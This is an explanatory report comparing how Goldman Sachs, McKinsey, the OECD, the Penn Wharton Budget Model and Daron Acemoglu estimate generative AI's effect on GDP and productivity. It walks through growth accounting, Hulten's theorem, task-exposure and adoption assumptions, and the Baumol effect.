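# Estimates of generative AI's effect on GDP and productivity by Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model

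## What the estimates measure, and the growth-accounting benchmark

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. It came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2023, banks, consultancies, international organisations and academic economists have estimated how much it will add to economic output, mostly over about ten years.

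The estimates differ widely. In 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI would add just under 1.5 percentage points (pp) a year to US labour productivity growth and 7% to global GDP. The McKinsey Global Institute put the gain at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, also in 2023. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a study for the OECD, estimated a gain of 0.25pp to 0.6pp a year in US total factor productivity growth. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, projected 1.5% more GDP by 2035. The lowest of the well-known figures comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), which estimated that total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

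Some of that spread is only a matter of units.

### GDP, two kinds of productivity, and business value

A claim that AI will make GDP 7% higher compares the level of GDP with AI to the level without it at some date. It implies nothing about growth after that date. If the gap opens over ten years and then stays at 7%, growth is a little under 0.7pp a year faster for those ten years and then returns to its old rate. If the gap opens over thirty years, growth is only about 0.2pp a year faster, so a level figure is not very useful as a forecast without a date.

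Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and forecasters usually quote its growth per year. An extra 1.5pp a year compounds to roughly 15% over ten years, a good deal more than a total gain of 7%. Output per hour can rise because workers use better methods or because each worker has more equipment.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is meant to exclude the contribution of equipment. Statisticians calculate its growth as the remainder after subtracting from output growth whatever the growth of inputs can account for. That remainder reflects better technology, but also better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses. According to the OECD, the economist Robert Solow attributed nearly 90% of the growth in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to this remainder.

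McKinsey's estimate, in trillions of dollars, measures something different. The National (2023) described it as equivalent to a sum of annual corporate profits across the world, which McKinsey added up from 63 uses of the technology. Profit is part of GDP but can change when GDP does not. If an insurer uses AI to win customers from a rival, it gains value without adding any to the economy. If competition forces every insurer to pass its savings on in lower premiums, the country is better off but profits don't change. Comparing the dollar figure, as a share of world GDP, with a productivity forecast therefore requires further assumptions.

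Commentators often confuse these quantities. Acemoglu complains in a footnote that some people use "productivity" to mean output per worker and others use it to mean TFP. Growth accounting explains why the two differ by a factor of about one and a half.

### Growth accounting and the conversion from TFP

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into contributions from capital, labour and TFP. In the form that Solow gave it, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* still uses for the official US figures, the equation is

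growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they sum to one. They rely on two assumptions, neither of which holds exactly. The first is that markets are competitive, so firms pay each input what its last unit contributes. The second is that doubling all inputs doubles output.

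Subtracting the growth of labour from both sides gives the growth of output per unit of labour:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital per worker)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also includes a small term for changes in the skill and experience of the workforce. According to its *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output per hour in private business outside farming grew by 2.2% in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8pp of this, more capital per hour 0.9pp and changes in the workforce 0.4pp, which do not sum to 2.2 because of rounding. TFP grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019. If AI added 0.5pp a year to TFP growth, it would raise the 2019–2025 rate by half.

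If AI raises TFP, the economy produces more with the same workers and machines. People save and invest some of the extra output, so the capital stock grows and raises output per worker again. Suppose the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%, close to what the Bureau's 2025 figures imply, and TFP rises by 3%. Output rises by 3% immediately. If capital then keeps pace with output, the capital stock also grows by 3%, which adds another 1.2% to output (40% of 3%). Capital then grows by a further 1.2%, which adds 0.48% to output, and so on. The increases in output add up to 5%, which is 3% divided by the labour share of 0.6.

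The rule is general. Once capital has caught up,

gain in labour productivity = gain in TFP ÷ labour share

Spread over ten years, the improvement in the example adds 0.3pp a year to TFP growth, which is equivalent to 0.5pp a year of labour productivity growth. Multiplying by the labour share, 0.6 here, converts labour productivity growth back to TFP growth, so 1.5pp a year of the former corresponds to 0.9pp a year of the latter. Filippucci and colleagues report their US result as both 0.25pp to 0.6pp of TFP and 0.4pp to 0.9pp of labour productivity, about what a labour share of two-thirds would give.

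The rule assumes that capital has had time to adjust, which may take longer than the ten years that most forecasts cover. It also leaves out investment that runs ahead of any TFP gain. A country that builds many data centres will raise its output per hour through the capital term, whether or not they raise TFP.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's four inputs

None of this tells a forecaster how large the TFP gain from AI will be. For that Acemoglu turns to a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that an economy spends 2% of its GDP on processing invoices, and a new tool makes the work 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it produced before with 0.2% fewer resources, and in other uses those resources will yield about 0.2% more output. Adding up over all activities gives Hulten's theorem:

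TFP gain ≈ sum over activities of (share of GDP × proportional cost saving)

The sum does not depend on how the activities fit together or where the freed resources go, because in competitive markets the last dollar spent is worth about the same everywhere. But this is an approximation for small changes. When an activity becomes much cheaper, its share of spending also changes, and the simple sum becomes inaccurate.

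In Acemoglu's model, producing the economy's output requires a long series of tasks, and either workers or capital (which includes software) can perform each one. AI lowers costs by taking a task over, or by helping the worker who still does it. Either way the effect enters as a cost saving, and so, as he put it in a column for Project Syndicate, the aggregate effect is just the share of tasks affected times the average saving. He splits each of these in two:

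TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour share of costs

= 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66%

The 20% is based on work by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to help grade the tasks in US occupations by how much of each task AI could perform. Acemoglu averaged these grades within occupations and weighted each occupation by its share of the national wage bill. Arnon got 40% from the same grades because he set a lower cutoff, which also counts tasks of which AI could do somewhat more than half.

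Exposure only means that AI could do the work. For the share of exposed tasks where using it would also save money, Acemoglu uses 23%, a figure from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated where computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, would save more than it cost. This step removes more than three-quarters of the potential gain and leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks. A figure for image recognition may not hold for software that writes and summarises.

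The 27% is the average saving in labour costs on tasks where people use AI. Acemoglu gets it by averaging two early studies, which Arnon summarises as a 40% gain in speed for professionals writing with ChatGPT (Noy and Zhang, 2023) and a 14% rise in completed work for customer-service staff with an AI assistant (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2023). Tasks also use capital, and the saving applies only to labour, so Acemoglu multiplies the 27% by the labour share in the industries concerned, 53.5%, to get an overall saving of 14.4%.

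Acemoglu's estimate amounts to only 0.064% a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator based on his formula, gives 0.07pp, which would raise US TFP growth from its recent trend of 1.0% a year to 1.07%. His ten-year total rises to about 0.9% if he includes a study that found much larger gains among programmers, or if he allows for a further fall in the price of AI chips.

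### Hard tasks, and the step to GDP

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high. The early studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn, where an action leads fairly directly to a result whose quality anyone can check. Much of the later use of AI will be in tasks that are harder to learn. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, gives the example of diagnosing a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on context. Without a clear measure of success to train on, an AI system mostly learns from what human practitioners do, so Acemoglu expects it to improve on them less.

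He classes at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that gains in the other 27% are a quarter as large. The average gain is then 0.73 + (0.27 × 0.25), or about 80% of the original one, which lowers the estimate from 0.66% to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative, but their effect on the estimate is small.

His GDP estimate also depends on investment. In his benchmark, the capital stock rises in proportion to TFP, which gives a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years. Dividing his TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% by a labour share of 57% reproduces this range, although his passage on hard tasks puts the limit for GDP that corresponds to the lower figure at 0.90%. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the upper bound rises to around 1.4% to 1.56%. He does not count that extra GDP as extra welfare, because people have to consume less to fund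 the additional investment. Other sources report his GDP figure differently. Walsh gives 1.1%, with a maximum of 1.8%, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives 1.1% to 1.6%.

The theorem is also compatible with larger estimates. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's result.

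*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much larger estimate, and shows how easily the formula can mislead. In its experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, each year of progress in AI models was associated with an 8% fall in the time a task took. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity gain of 175%, which the paper multiplies by 19.9% of tasks and a 57% labour share to get about 20%. This calculation omits the 23% for profitable use. It also treats the productivity gain as a cost saving, although costs cannot fall by more than 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%. Using 64% instead of 175% lowers the estimate to about 7%, and including the 23% lowers it further to 1.7%. That is still two and a half times Acemoglu's estimate, so newer evidence on task-level gains does matter, though far less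 than the 20% suggests.

### New products, new tasks and faster research

The formula measures the savings from doing existing tasks at lower cost. It leaves out new goods and services, new kinds of work, and discoveries that scientists make sooner by using AI. Acemoglu also excludes improvements in tasks that machines already perform, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over.

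His general defence is the ten-year horizon. He writes in Project Syndicate that nobody can say with confidence what AI will do in twenty or thirty years, but that most effects within a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. He briefly mentions AI's advances in research, such as predicting protein structures and finding new crystals, and judges that large-scale changes of this kind are unlikely within ten years. He made this forecast about science in 2024, and his model provides no evidence for or against it.

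New tasks trouble him more, because he believes they could raise productivity substantially. He sees little sign that the AI industry is aiming at them, and he doubts that all of them would be welcome. Deepfakes, manipulative advertising and automated cyberattacks can all generate revenue, and so can defences against them. Drawing on a study of social media, he estimates that $53 of revenue per user per month can come with $19 of harm. He also sketches a case in which AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls the exercise very speculative. It gives a reason not to assume that every omitted task would be beneficial, but it does not show that the omitted harms and benefits cancel out.

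Walsh reports that Acemoglu would change his mind about the size of the effect if AI reached a larger fraction of tasks within the decade or became able to make new discoveries, such as drugs and materials. Raising the formula's first two inputs can account for wider reach, but accounting for discoveries would require a different model.

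## Goldman Sachs and McKinsey: the case for a large gain

In TFP terms, the Goldman Sachs economists' estimate is about fourteen times Acemoglu's, and it does not depend on AI making scientific discoveries. They began much as he did, with a list of the tasks in US jobs and a judgement about which ones AI could perform. McKinsey made one estimate this way and a second, which became famous, from a list of business uses.

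### How Goldman got to a quarter of US work

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani did the analysis for the March 2023 report by Hatzius and colleagues. They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes over 900 occupations. It sorts work into 39 general activities and rates the difficulty of each from 1 to 7. After reviewing what others had written about likely uses, Briggs and Kodnani judged that generative AI could do 13 of the 39, most of them office work such as gathering information, analysing data, scheduling and paperwork.

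They also assumed that AI could do tasks only up to difficulty 4. In their examples, AI could complete a small business's tax forms (difficulty 4) and review a budget, but it could not serve as benefits director of a large computer sales firm (difficulty 6) or study international tax law.

For each occupation, they then averaged across tasks, giving more weight to important and complex ones, to estimate the share of the workload that AI could take over. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations whose workers spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. Weighting occupations by employment gave an overall share of 25% in the US and 24% in the euro area. Within the US, the share was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in law, 6% in construction and 4% in maintenance. For the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries, assumed no effect on farming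 in emerging economies, and got 18%. The widely quoted figure of 300 million jobs "exposed to automation" comes from this global estimate. It is the sum of the exposed parts of jobs, not the number of people who would lose their jobs.

The 25% estimate was not high by the standards of 2023. Briggs and Kodnani list five other studies with central estimates between 23% and 47%, although some of those also covered robots.

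The next step matters more for the result and has less support. Briggs and Kodnani treat workers as likely to be replaced if AI could do at least half of their job, as helped by AI if it could do 10% to 49%, and as largely unaffected if it could do less than 10%. On these cut-offs, AI replaces 7% of US workers, helps 63% and leaves 30% largely unaffected. Briggs and Kodnani introduce the cut-offs "for illustration", but they use the 7% directly in their productivity estimate.

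### Three effects that add up to 1.5 points

Briggs and Kodnani add up three effects to get from jobs to productivity. Workers who keep their jobs produce more, because they spend at least some of the time AI frees on other productive work. Firms that replace workers get the same output from fewer people. Most of the replaced workers then find new jobs, which Briggs and Kodnani assume are slightly less productive than the old ones, so total output rises but output per worker falls a little. Together, the three effects would add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, nearly doubling the recent rate of 1.5%.

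Most of the boost comes from workers who keep their jobs. With no displacement, it is still 1.2 percentage points (1.3 in their chart), so the large headline estimate does not depend on large job losses.

The evidence for how much those workers gain comes from five studies of firms that had adopted AI. After adoption, annual growth in output per worker at these firms rose by between 1.7pp and 6.8pp, with a median of 2.6pp. Goldman's number looks cautious by comparison. If 1.2pp for the whole economy comes from the 70% of workers in exposed jobs, each of them gains about 1.7pp a year, which is the bottom of the range.

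But the studies appeared between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so they concern older kinds of AI, and Briggs and Kodnani admit that this makes them hard to extrapolate. They also concern early adopters, which are probably the firms with the most to gain. And a firm may gain from a new system for only a few years. If firms adopted AI at different times, the gains would be spread over a longer period, but fewer firms would be gaining in any one year. The estimate depends on a decade-long boost to the whole economy, which studies of individual firms cannot show.

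The other argument, probably the more persuasive one, is historical. US labour productivity growth was around 1.5 percentage points a year higher for ten years after the electric motor, and again after the personal computer. Generative AI could plausibly do the same if it is also useful in most industries and easy to pick up. Briggs and Kodnani think the ease of use is new, because anyone who can type a request can use ChatGPT, which reached a million users in five days. On displaced workers, they cite the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

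But two precedents are not many, and their match with Briggs and Kodnani's 1.5pp estimate is less striking given the range of results they got by changing their assumptions.

| What changes from the baseline | Boost to US labour productivity growth, pp a year |
|---|---|
| AI much less powerful (difficulty 2) | 0.3 |
| Gains spread over 30 years | 0.5 |
| Gains spread over 20 years | 0.7 |
| AI slightly less powerful | 0.8 |
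| No workers displaced | 1.3 |
| Baseline (difficulty 4, ten years) | 1.5 |
| AI slightly more powerful | 2.4 |
| Many more workers displaced | 2.4 |
| AI much more powerful (difficulty 6) | 2.9 |

The estimated annual boost depends most on how capable AI is, ranging from 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. At the low end, AI can skim a short article for the main point; at the high end, it can analyse the cost of medical care at every US hospital. The second most important factor is how quickly the gains arrive. Spreading the same gains over thirty years cuts the annual boost to a third.

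Raising the difficulty ceiling from 4 to 6, to represent more powerful AI, increases the exposed share of US work only from 25% to 27% but almost doubles the productivity boost. The harder tasks may push many jobs over the 50% line, so that far more workers count as replaced. Briggs and Kodnani do not give the intermediate figures, so nobody outside the bank can check this explanation.

### When the ten years start, and the missing half of world GDP

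Briggs and Kodnani's 1.5pp estimate covers the ten years starting around when half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not the decade after 2023. The electric motor and the personal computer took roughly twenty years from the breakthrough to reach that level of adoption, and a similar lag for generative AI would mean the early 2040s. Briggs and Kodnani called the timing hard to predict, and they were unsure enough about both capability and adoption to leave the result out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts.

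Briggs and Kodnani extend the US result to other countries according to their mix of industries, and estimate a boost to world productivity growth of 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 15%. But their headline figure is a gain of 7% of world GDP, or almost $7 trillion, also over ten years. They write that the 1.4-point boost implies the 7% gain, but don't explain how. They say emerging economies would probably feel the effect later, but don't say they adjusted the total for this.

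In a later article, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could raise world GDP by up to 15% in the long run if displaced workers find new jobs and there is enough capital, but it gives two reasons to expect somewhat less. The bank's forecasts already assume continuing technological progress, so adding all of AI's effect on top would count some of it twice. Underlying productivity growth has also been slowing, as it tends to do when countries develop. Either reason might account for part of the gap between 15% and 7%, but the bank does not say so, and it does not otherwise explain the 7% figure.

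### What the bank itself went on to forecast

In October 2023, seven months after the original report, Goldman's economists added AI to their growth forecasts, but the gains were much smaller than in that report. As Anstey reported for Bloomberg, they added 0.1pp to US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4pp in 2034, which took the forecast for that year to 2.3%. The euro area would gain 0.3pp by 2034, Japan 0.3pp by 2033 and China 0.2pp by 2034.

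If the US boost climbs steadily between those dates, GDP in 2034 will be about 2% higher than it would have been without AI. The 1.5pp estimate implies a 16% gain over its ten years. The two are compatible because the October forecast covers only the early part of adoption, and the boost is still growing when it ends. Still, the 2% figure, not the 16%, reflects what Goldman expected in late 2023 for the following decade. It is not far above Acemoglu's GDP estimate of around 1%.

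The economists' reasoning had also become more cautious. According to Anstey, they did not regard AI as "paradigm-shifting" in the way the industrial revolution and the spread of electricity were, and counted only three such breaks since the 1500s. This is hard to reconcile with the March report, which cited the electric motor as one of its two precedents for a 1.5pp boost. Briggs and Kodnani would presumably answer that generative AI can raise productivity growth for ten years without starting a new era. They expected it mostly to automate easier but time-consuming tasks, and called the more extreme predictions very premature.

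A year after the original report, Briggs told Goldman Sachs in an interview that the forecast had not changed. Little in the data could have changed it, since the bank assumed no boost before 2027 and only about 5% of US companies reported using generative AI in regular production. He pointed to studies of particular uses in which productivity rose by 25% on average, and to heavy investment in chips. But adoption was still low, and executives surveyed expected little effect within three years and a significant one within three to ten.

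By August 2025, 9.3% of firms were using generative AI in production. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce* (2025) restates the bank's earlier estimate as a level effect, with labour productivity about 15% higher in the US and other developed markets once firms have fully adopted the technology. Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated that 6% to 7% of US workers would be displaced, with a range of 3% to 14%, and expected unemployment to rise by half a percentage point during the transition.

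Goldman's productivity estimate has hardly changed since. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Briggs and Dong were still using 15%, along with the original estimate that AI could automate 25% of work hours. Hatzius cited 1.5pp a year again in April, in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Five-Minute Brief* (2026), and Briggs repeated the 15% on a Goldman Sachs podcast in July. It is a little surprising that the estimate did not rise, because AI models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, and the difficulty of the tasks AI could perform was the most important factor in the bank's own scenarios. Goldman's economists may think that slow adoption offsets the better models, but in their framework adoption mainly affects when the gain arrives, not its eventual size.

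The displacement figure did rise, to 9% of US workers, or 15 million people over ten years, but Briggs now calculates it differently. In 2023 he and Kodnani estimated how many jobs AI would replace and used that to estimate the productivity gain. In 2026 he starts from the 15% productivity gain and multiplies it by the amount of displacement that such gains from technology have caused in the past. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* gives the ratio as about half a percentage point of extra job destruction for each 1% of productivity. That would make 7.5%, so Briggs probably used a ratio nearer 0.6. Because the 9% is calculated from the 15%, it is not evidence for the 15%, and its rise does not show that the bank expects more from AI than before.

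Briggs expects the displaced workers to find new jobs. The US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, and he estimates that a 5% faster pace of job creation would be enough to absorb them. If they did not find new jobs, output per worker could still rise by 15% while GDP rose by much less.

Goldman's forecasts for the whole economy are modest by comparison. In its work on US potential growth, the bank expects productivity to grow 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, with AI as one reason for the increase. Adding the full 1.5pp boost to the 2023 trend of 1.5% would give about 3%. As of early 2026, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker had found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but none yet across the whole economy, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide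 level’*. This finding is consistent with either a boost that starts in 2027 or no boost at all.

### McKinsey's 63 uses

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, contains two largely separate calculations. The famous one estimates what businesses could gain. McKinsey identified 63 uses of generative AI across 16 business functions, such as marketing and customer service, and estimated what each would be worth if companies worldwide adopted it. The total is $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year.

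About 75% of this comes from four areas: customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. McKinsey thought AI could replace 20% to 45% of current spending on software engineering by drafting, correcting and reworking code, Gordon and Murray (2023) reported in *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy*. In customer operations, machines already handled half of the contacts at North American banks, telecommunications companies and utilities, and generative AI could cut the number that people handle by up to half.

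An advantage of this method is that a manager can compare the claim about customer calls with what happens in a call centre, which is hard to do with a share of O\*NET activities. The method also captures gains that a task-based formula misses, such as extra sales from better-targeted advertising or a drug candidate that chemists find sooner.

McKinsey's total is much less suitable for estimating GDP. It measures business value rather than output, and it has no date. It is the value of the uses once companies have adopted them, whenever that may be. McKinsey was careful to write that generative AI could add "the equivalent of" the total, but then compared it with the GDP of the United Kingdom, $3.1 trillion in 2021, which makes the qualification easy to forget. The headline on Gordon and Murray's article left out both the qualification and the lower end of the range.

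McKinsey's range is roughly 2.6% to 4.4% of world GDP, which is smaller than Goldman's 7%. These percentages assume a world GDP of about $100 trillion, because Goldman's economists equate 7% of it with almost $7 trillion. McKinsey says its total would roughly double if it included generative AI built into the software that people use for other work.

McKinsey also states that the 63 uses would increase the impact of all artificial intelligence by 15% to 40%. This implies that older kinds of AI, such as programs that forecast demand or detect fraud, are worth roughly $11 trillion to $17 trillion a year. Companies had been using those programs for years by 2023, but few people would argue that they had made the world economy 11% larger. McKinsey's totals for AI are the potential gain if every company used the technology wherever it fits. A growth forecast depends on how much of that gain companies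 will actually obtain.

### McKinsey's model of work activities

McKinsey's other calculation is much less well known and closer to what economists do. McKinsey split about 850 occupations into activities, then modelled when technology would be able to perform each one and how quickly employers would then adopt it. From the hours of work this would free, it estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040.

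The top of that range is six times the bottom. By 2040, output per hour would be a little under 2% higher than it would otherwise be at the low end, and about 11% higher at the high end. The outcome depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and whether people whose tasks disappear move into other productive work.

McKinsey also gives a much larger range, reaching more than 3pp a year, for generative AI combined with every other technology that can automate work, including robots and older software. That range includes physical work, which Briggs and Kodnani excluded, so it is not comparable with Goldman's baseline of 1.5pp. McKinsey's range for generative AI alone, 0.1pp to 0.6pp, is comparable, and its top is less than half of Goldman's baseline.

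Converted to TFP with a labour share of 60%, McKinsey's range is 0.06pp to 0.36pp a year. The low end is about the same as the best-known sceptical estimate, Acemoglu's, which is a little over 0.06pp, and the high end is between five and six times as large, although the press presented McKinsey's report as a forecast of trillions of dollars. Adding the productivity range to McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion would double-count some gains. An hour that a customer-service worker saves would appear in both, once as a lower cost to the company and once as time free for other work.

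## The OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model: building up from tasks and adoption

In Goldman's framework, the speed of adoption mostly determines when the gain from AI arrives. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, multiply three numbers, including adoption, to estimate the gain over ten years. For the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that projects the US federal budget, Arnon added an adoption curve to Acemoglu's formula.

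### Sector gains in the OECD estimate

Filippucci and colleagues first estimate how much TFP each sector would gain over ten years:

sector TFP gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

With a gain of 30% per task, half of the tasks exposed and 40% of firms using AI, a sector would gain 6%.

They use the same 30% in four of their five scenarios. In *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, which accompanies a later version of the work, Filippucci, Gal and Schief average seven studies and get 37%, or 31% without the three on coding. Some of these studies measured time saved and others measured extra output, and the two percentages aren't directly comparable, since someone who writes a report in 40% less time can write 67% more reports per hour. In terms of output per hour, the seven studies average 57%, so 30% looks cautious even for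 the AI of 2020 to 2023, when the experiments took place. But the experiments may have covered tasks that suit AI unusually well, and many firms have struggled to get beyond pilot projects.

The OECD economists also apply the 30% to the whole cost of a task, whereas Acemoglu applies his 27% only to labour, which reduces it to 14.4%. Including the other costs roughly doubles the result. The OECD economists argue that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and some office space. That is convincing for a programmer's workspace, but less so for capital whose cost has little to do with working hours, such as a company's patents.

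For exposure they use the work of Eloundou and colleagues, as Acemoglu did, but choose a different measure from it. Human raters judged whether AI would let a worker do each task at least 50% faster, a threshold that *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls conservatively high. If the raters were right, the average gain on exposed tasks should be at least 50%, not 30%. The baseline measure covers what the language models of 2023 could do by themselves. A second measure, "expanded capabilities", adds tasks that would need extra software built on those models. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) finds that between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, computing, media and professional services are exposed, depending on the measure. In agriculture, mining and construction the range is about 10%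 to 30%.

Adoption after ten years is either 23%, as it was for electricity, or 40%, as for computers and the internet. Acemoglu's figure for profitable use is also 23%, but the adoption figure is a share of firms, and the formula treats each of those firms as if it used AI on every exposed task.

*The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that ten-year productivity gains range from 1–2% in manual work to 15–20% in knowledge-intensive services. The top of that range requires very fast adoption, because 40% adoption gives a gain of only 9.6% even when 80% of tasks are exposed to AI.

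### Input-output links and the Baumol effect

The simplest way to estimate the gain for the whole economy is to add up the sectors' gains with Hulten's theorem. The OECD team uses a model of the whole economy to adjust this total in two ways. The first adjustment raises the total because sectors buy from each other. If AI makes accounting cheaper, a car maker's costs fall even if it never uses AI. The second adjustment, for the Baumol effect (named after the economist William Baumol), usually lowers the total.

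Suppose that half of an economy's workers give legal advice and half care for the elderly, and that AI doubles what each lawyer can do. If people keep splitting their spending evenly between the two services, total output rises by 41%. If they instead want the two in fixed proportions, however cheap legal advice becomes, a third of the workers can supply the advice while the other two-thirds provide care. Output of each service then rises by 33%, and law's share of spending falls from a half to a third. The gain is smaller because people now spend a larger share of their money on care, which AI did not improve.

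If nobody can change jobs, the economy gains nothing. The lawyers produce twice as much advice as before, but nobody has any use for the extra, and the amount of care stays the same. This explains why Filippucci and colleagues show, in the OECD model, that the Baumol effect is larger when workers can't move into slow-growing sectors, even though economists often describe the effect as the harm done by that move. When workers can't move, the price of the fast-growing sector's output has to fall further to find buyers, and the resulting loss is greater than the gain from keeping workers in the productive sector.

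The share of spending does shrink in practice. Filippucci and colleagues cite US computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

### Five scenarios

The team's scenarios combine these assumptions as follows.

| Scenario | Gain per task | Tasks exposed | Firms using AI after ten years | Demand, and movement between sectors |
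|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low adoption | 30% | Baseline | 23% | Fairly elastic, free |
| 2. High adoption | 30% | Expanded | 40% | Fairly elastic, free |
| 3. High adoption, uneven gains | 30% | Expanded | 40% on average, faster in knowledge-intensive sectors | Inelastic, blocked |
| 4. Very large, concentrated gains | 100% in the most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | Baseline | 40% | Inelastic, blocked |
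| 5. AI with robots | 30% | Expanded, plus physical tasks | 40% | Inelastic, blocked |

The first three scenarios produce the main US range of 0.25pp to 0.6pp of TFP growth a year, or 0.4pp to 0.9pp of labour productivity growth, with scenario 1 at the low end and scenario 2 at the high end. Adoption explains most of the difference between those two. Raising it from 23% to 40% multiplies the gain by about 1.7, and wider exposure multiplies it by a further 1.4 or so.

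Even the low end is almost four times Acemoglu's estimate, although both use the 23% figure and nearly the same gain per task. Applying that gain to all costs accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from broader exposure and the links between sectors.

Scenario 4 is modeled on the computer boom of the late 1990s, when a few industries made very large gains. The Baumol effect reduces its total by a third. In Scenario 5, robots spread the gains to manual work, so there is no Baumol effect. Its total is larger than that of any main scenario. Later papers in the series leave robots out because it is unclear how soon progress in generative AI will carry over to them.

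A loss of a third is large, but it requires severe assumptions. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) found in a short update, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, that the effect is large only if demand responds too little to prices and workers and capital can't move freely. Some workers will find it hard to change sectors, but it is hard to imagine nobody moving for ten years. Adoption matters more for a forecast of the next decade.

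### From the US to the G7 and the world

In April 2024, before the team's November estimate, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2024) published *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, which reviewed how AI might affect the economy but left the size of the total gain open. They asked whether gains at leading firms would spread to others, and whether automation would push workers into sectors with little productivity growth. They also thought AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could speed up research and improve itself. The November model addresses the question about sectors but has no term for faster research.

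In 2025 Filippucci and colleagues extended the estimates to the G7 countries. The questions in official surveys of AI use differ between countries, so the team made the figures comparable by counting only firms that use AI in their core business. A firm does not count just because an employee sometimes drafts an email with a chatbot. They then projected each country's adoption to 2034 along an S-shaped curve, assuming that AI spreads at the pace of electricity, of computers and the internet, or of mobile phones.

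The projected gain in labour productivity growth is 0.4pp to 1.3pp a year in the US and the UK, and 0.2pp to 0.8pp in Italy and Japan. Part of the difference comes from adoption, which reaches 30% to 60% in the US but only 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. Part comes from the mix of industries, since the five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the US economy but only about 15% of the Japanese, Italian and German economies.

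For the US, the low end is the same as in 2024, and the high end has risen from 0.9pp to 1.3pp. The high end rose because of a new fast scenario, based on mobile phones, in which adoption reaches about 60% instead of 40%. The rise does not reflect improvements in AI since 2023, because the gain per task is still 30% and the raters' judgements are still about 2023 models. The 2026 update projects up to 0.9pp a year of US TFP growth, which is about the same as 1.3pp of labour productivity growth.

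In *AI Meets Trade*, published in March 2026, Filippucci and colleagues switched to estimating real income per head, which also depends on import and export prices, for the OECD and G20 countries. They count only the gains from further adoption, whereas the earlier papers also counted gains from adoption that had already happened. In the central scenario, in which AI spreads as computers and the internet did, it adds between 0.1pp and 0.95pp to annual growth in real income per head over ten years, with the US near the top. The gains are about 50% larger on average if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, and about 40% smaller if it spreads at the speed of electricity.

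Trade helps countries that are slow to adopt, because AI makes their imports cheaper. Up to half of the gain in the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD comes from abroad. The OECD also modelled what happens to each country if every other country adopts AI and it does not. Its imports get cheaper, but so do the competing products of other countries, and the lost export revenue limits its benefit from trade. The loss is greatest for countries that sell the services AI improves most. Trade also probably weakens the Baumol effect, since a country no longer has to produce the same mix of goods and services that it consumes.

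Like Goldman's economists, the team warns that adding its figures to existing growth forecasts would count some progress twice.

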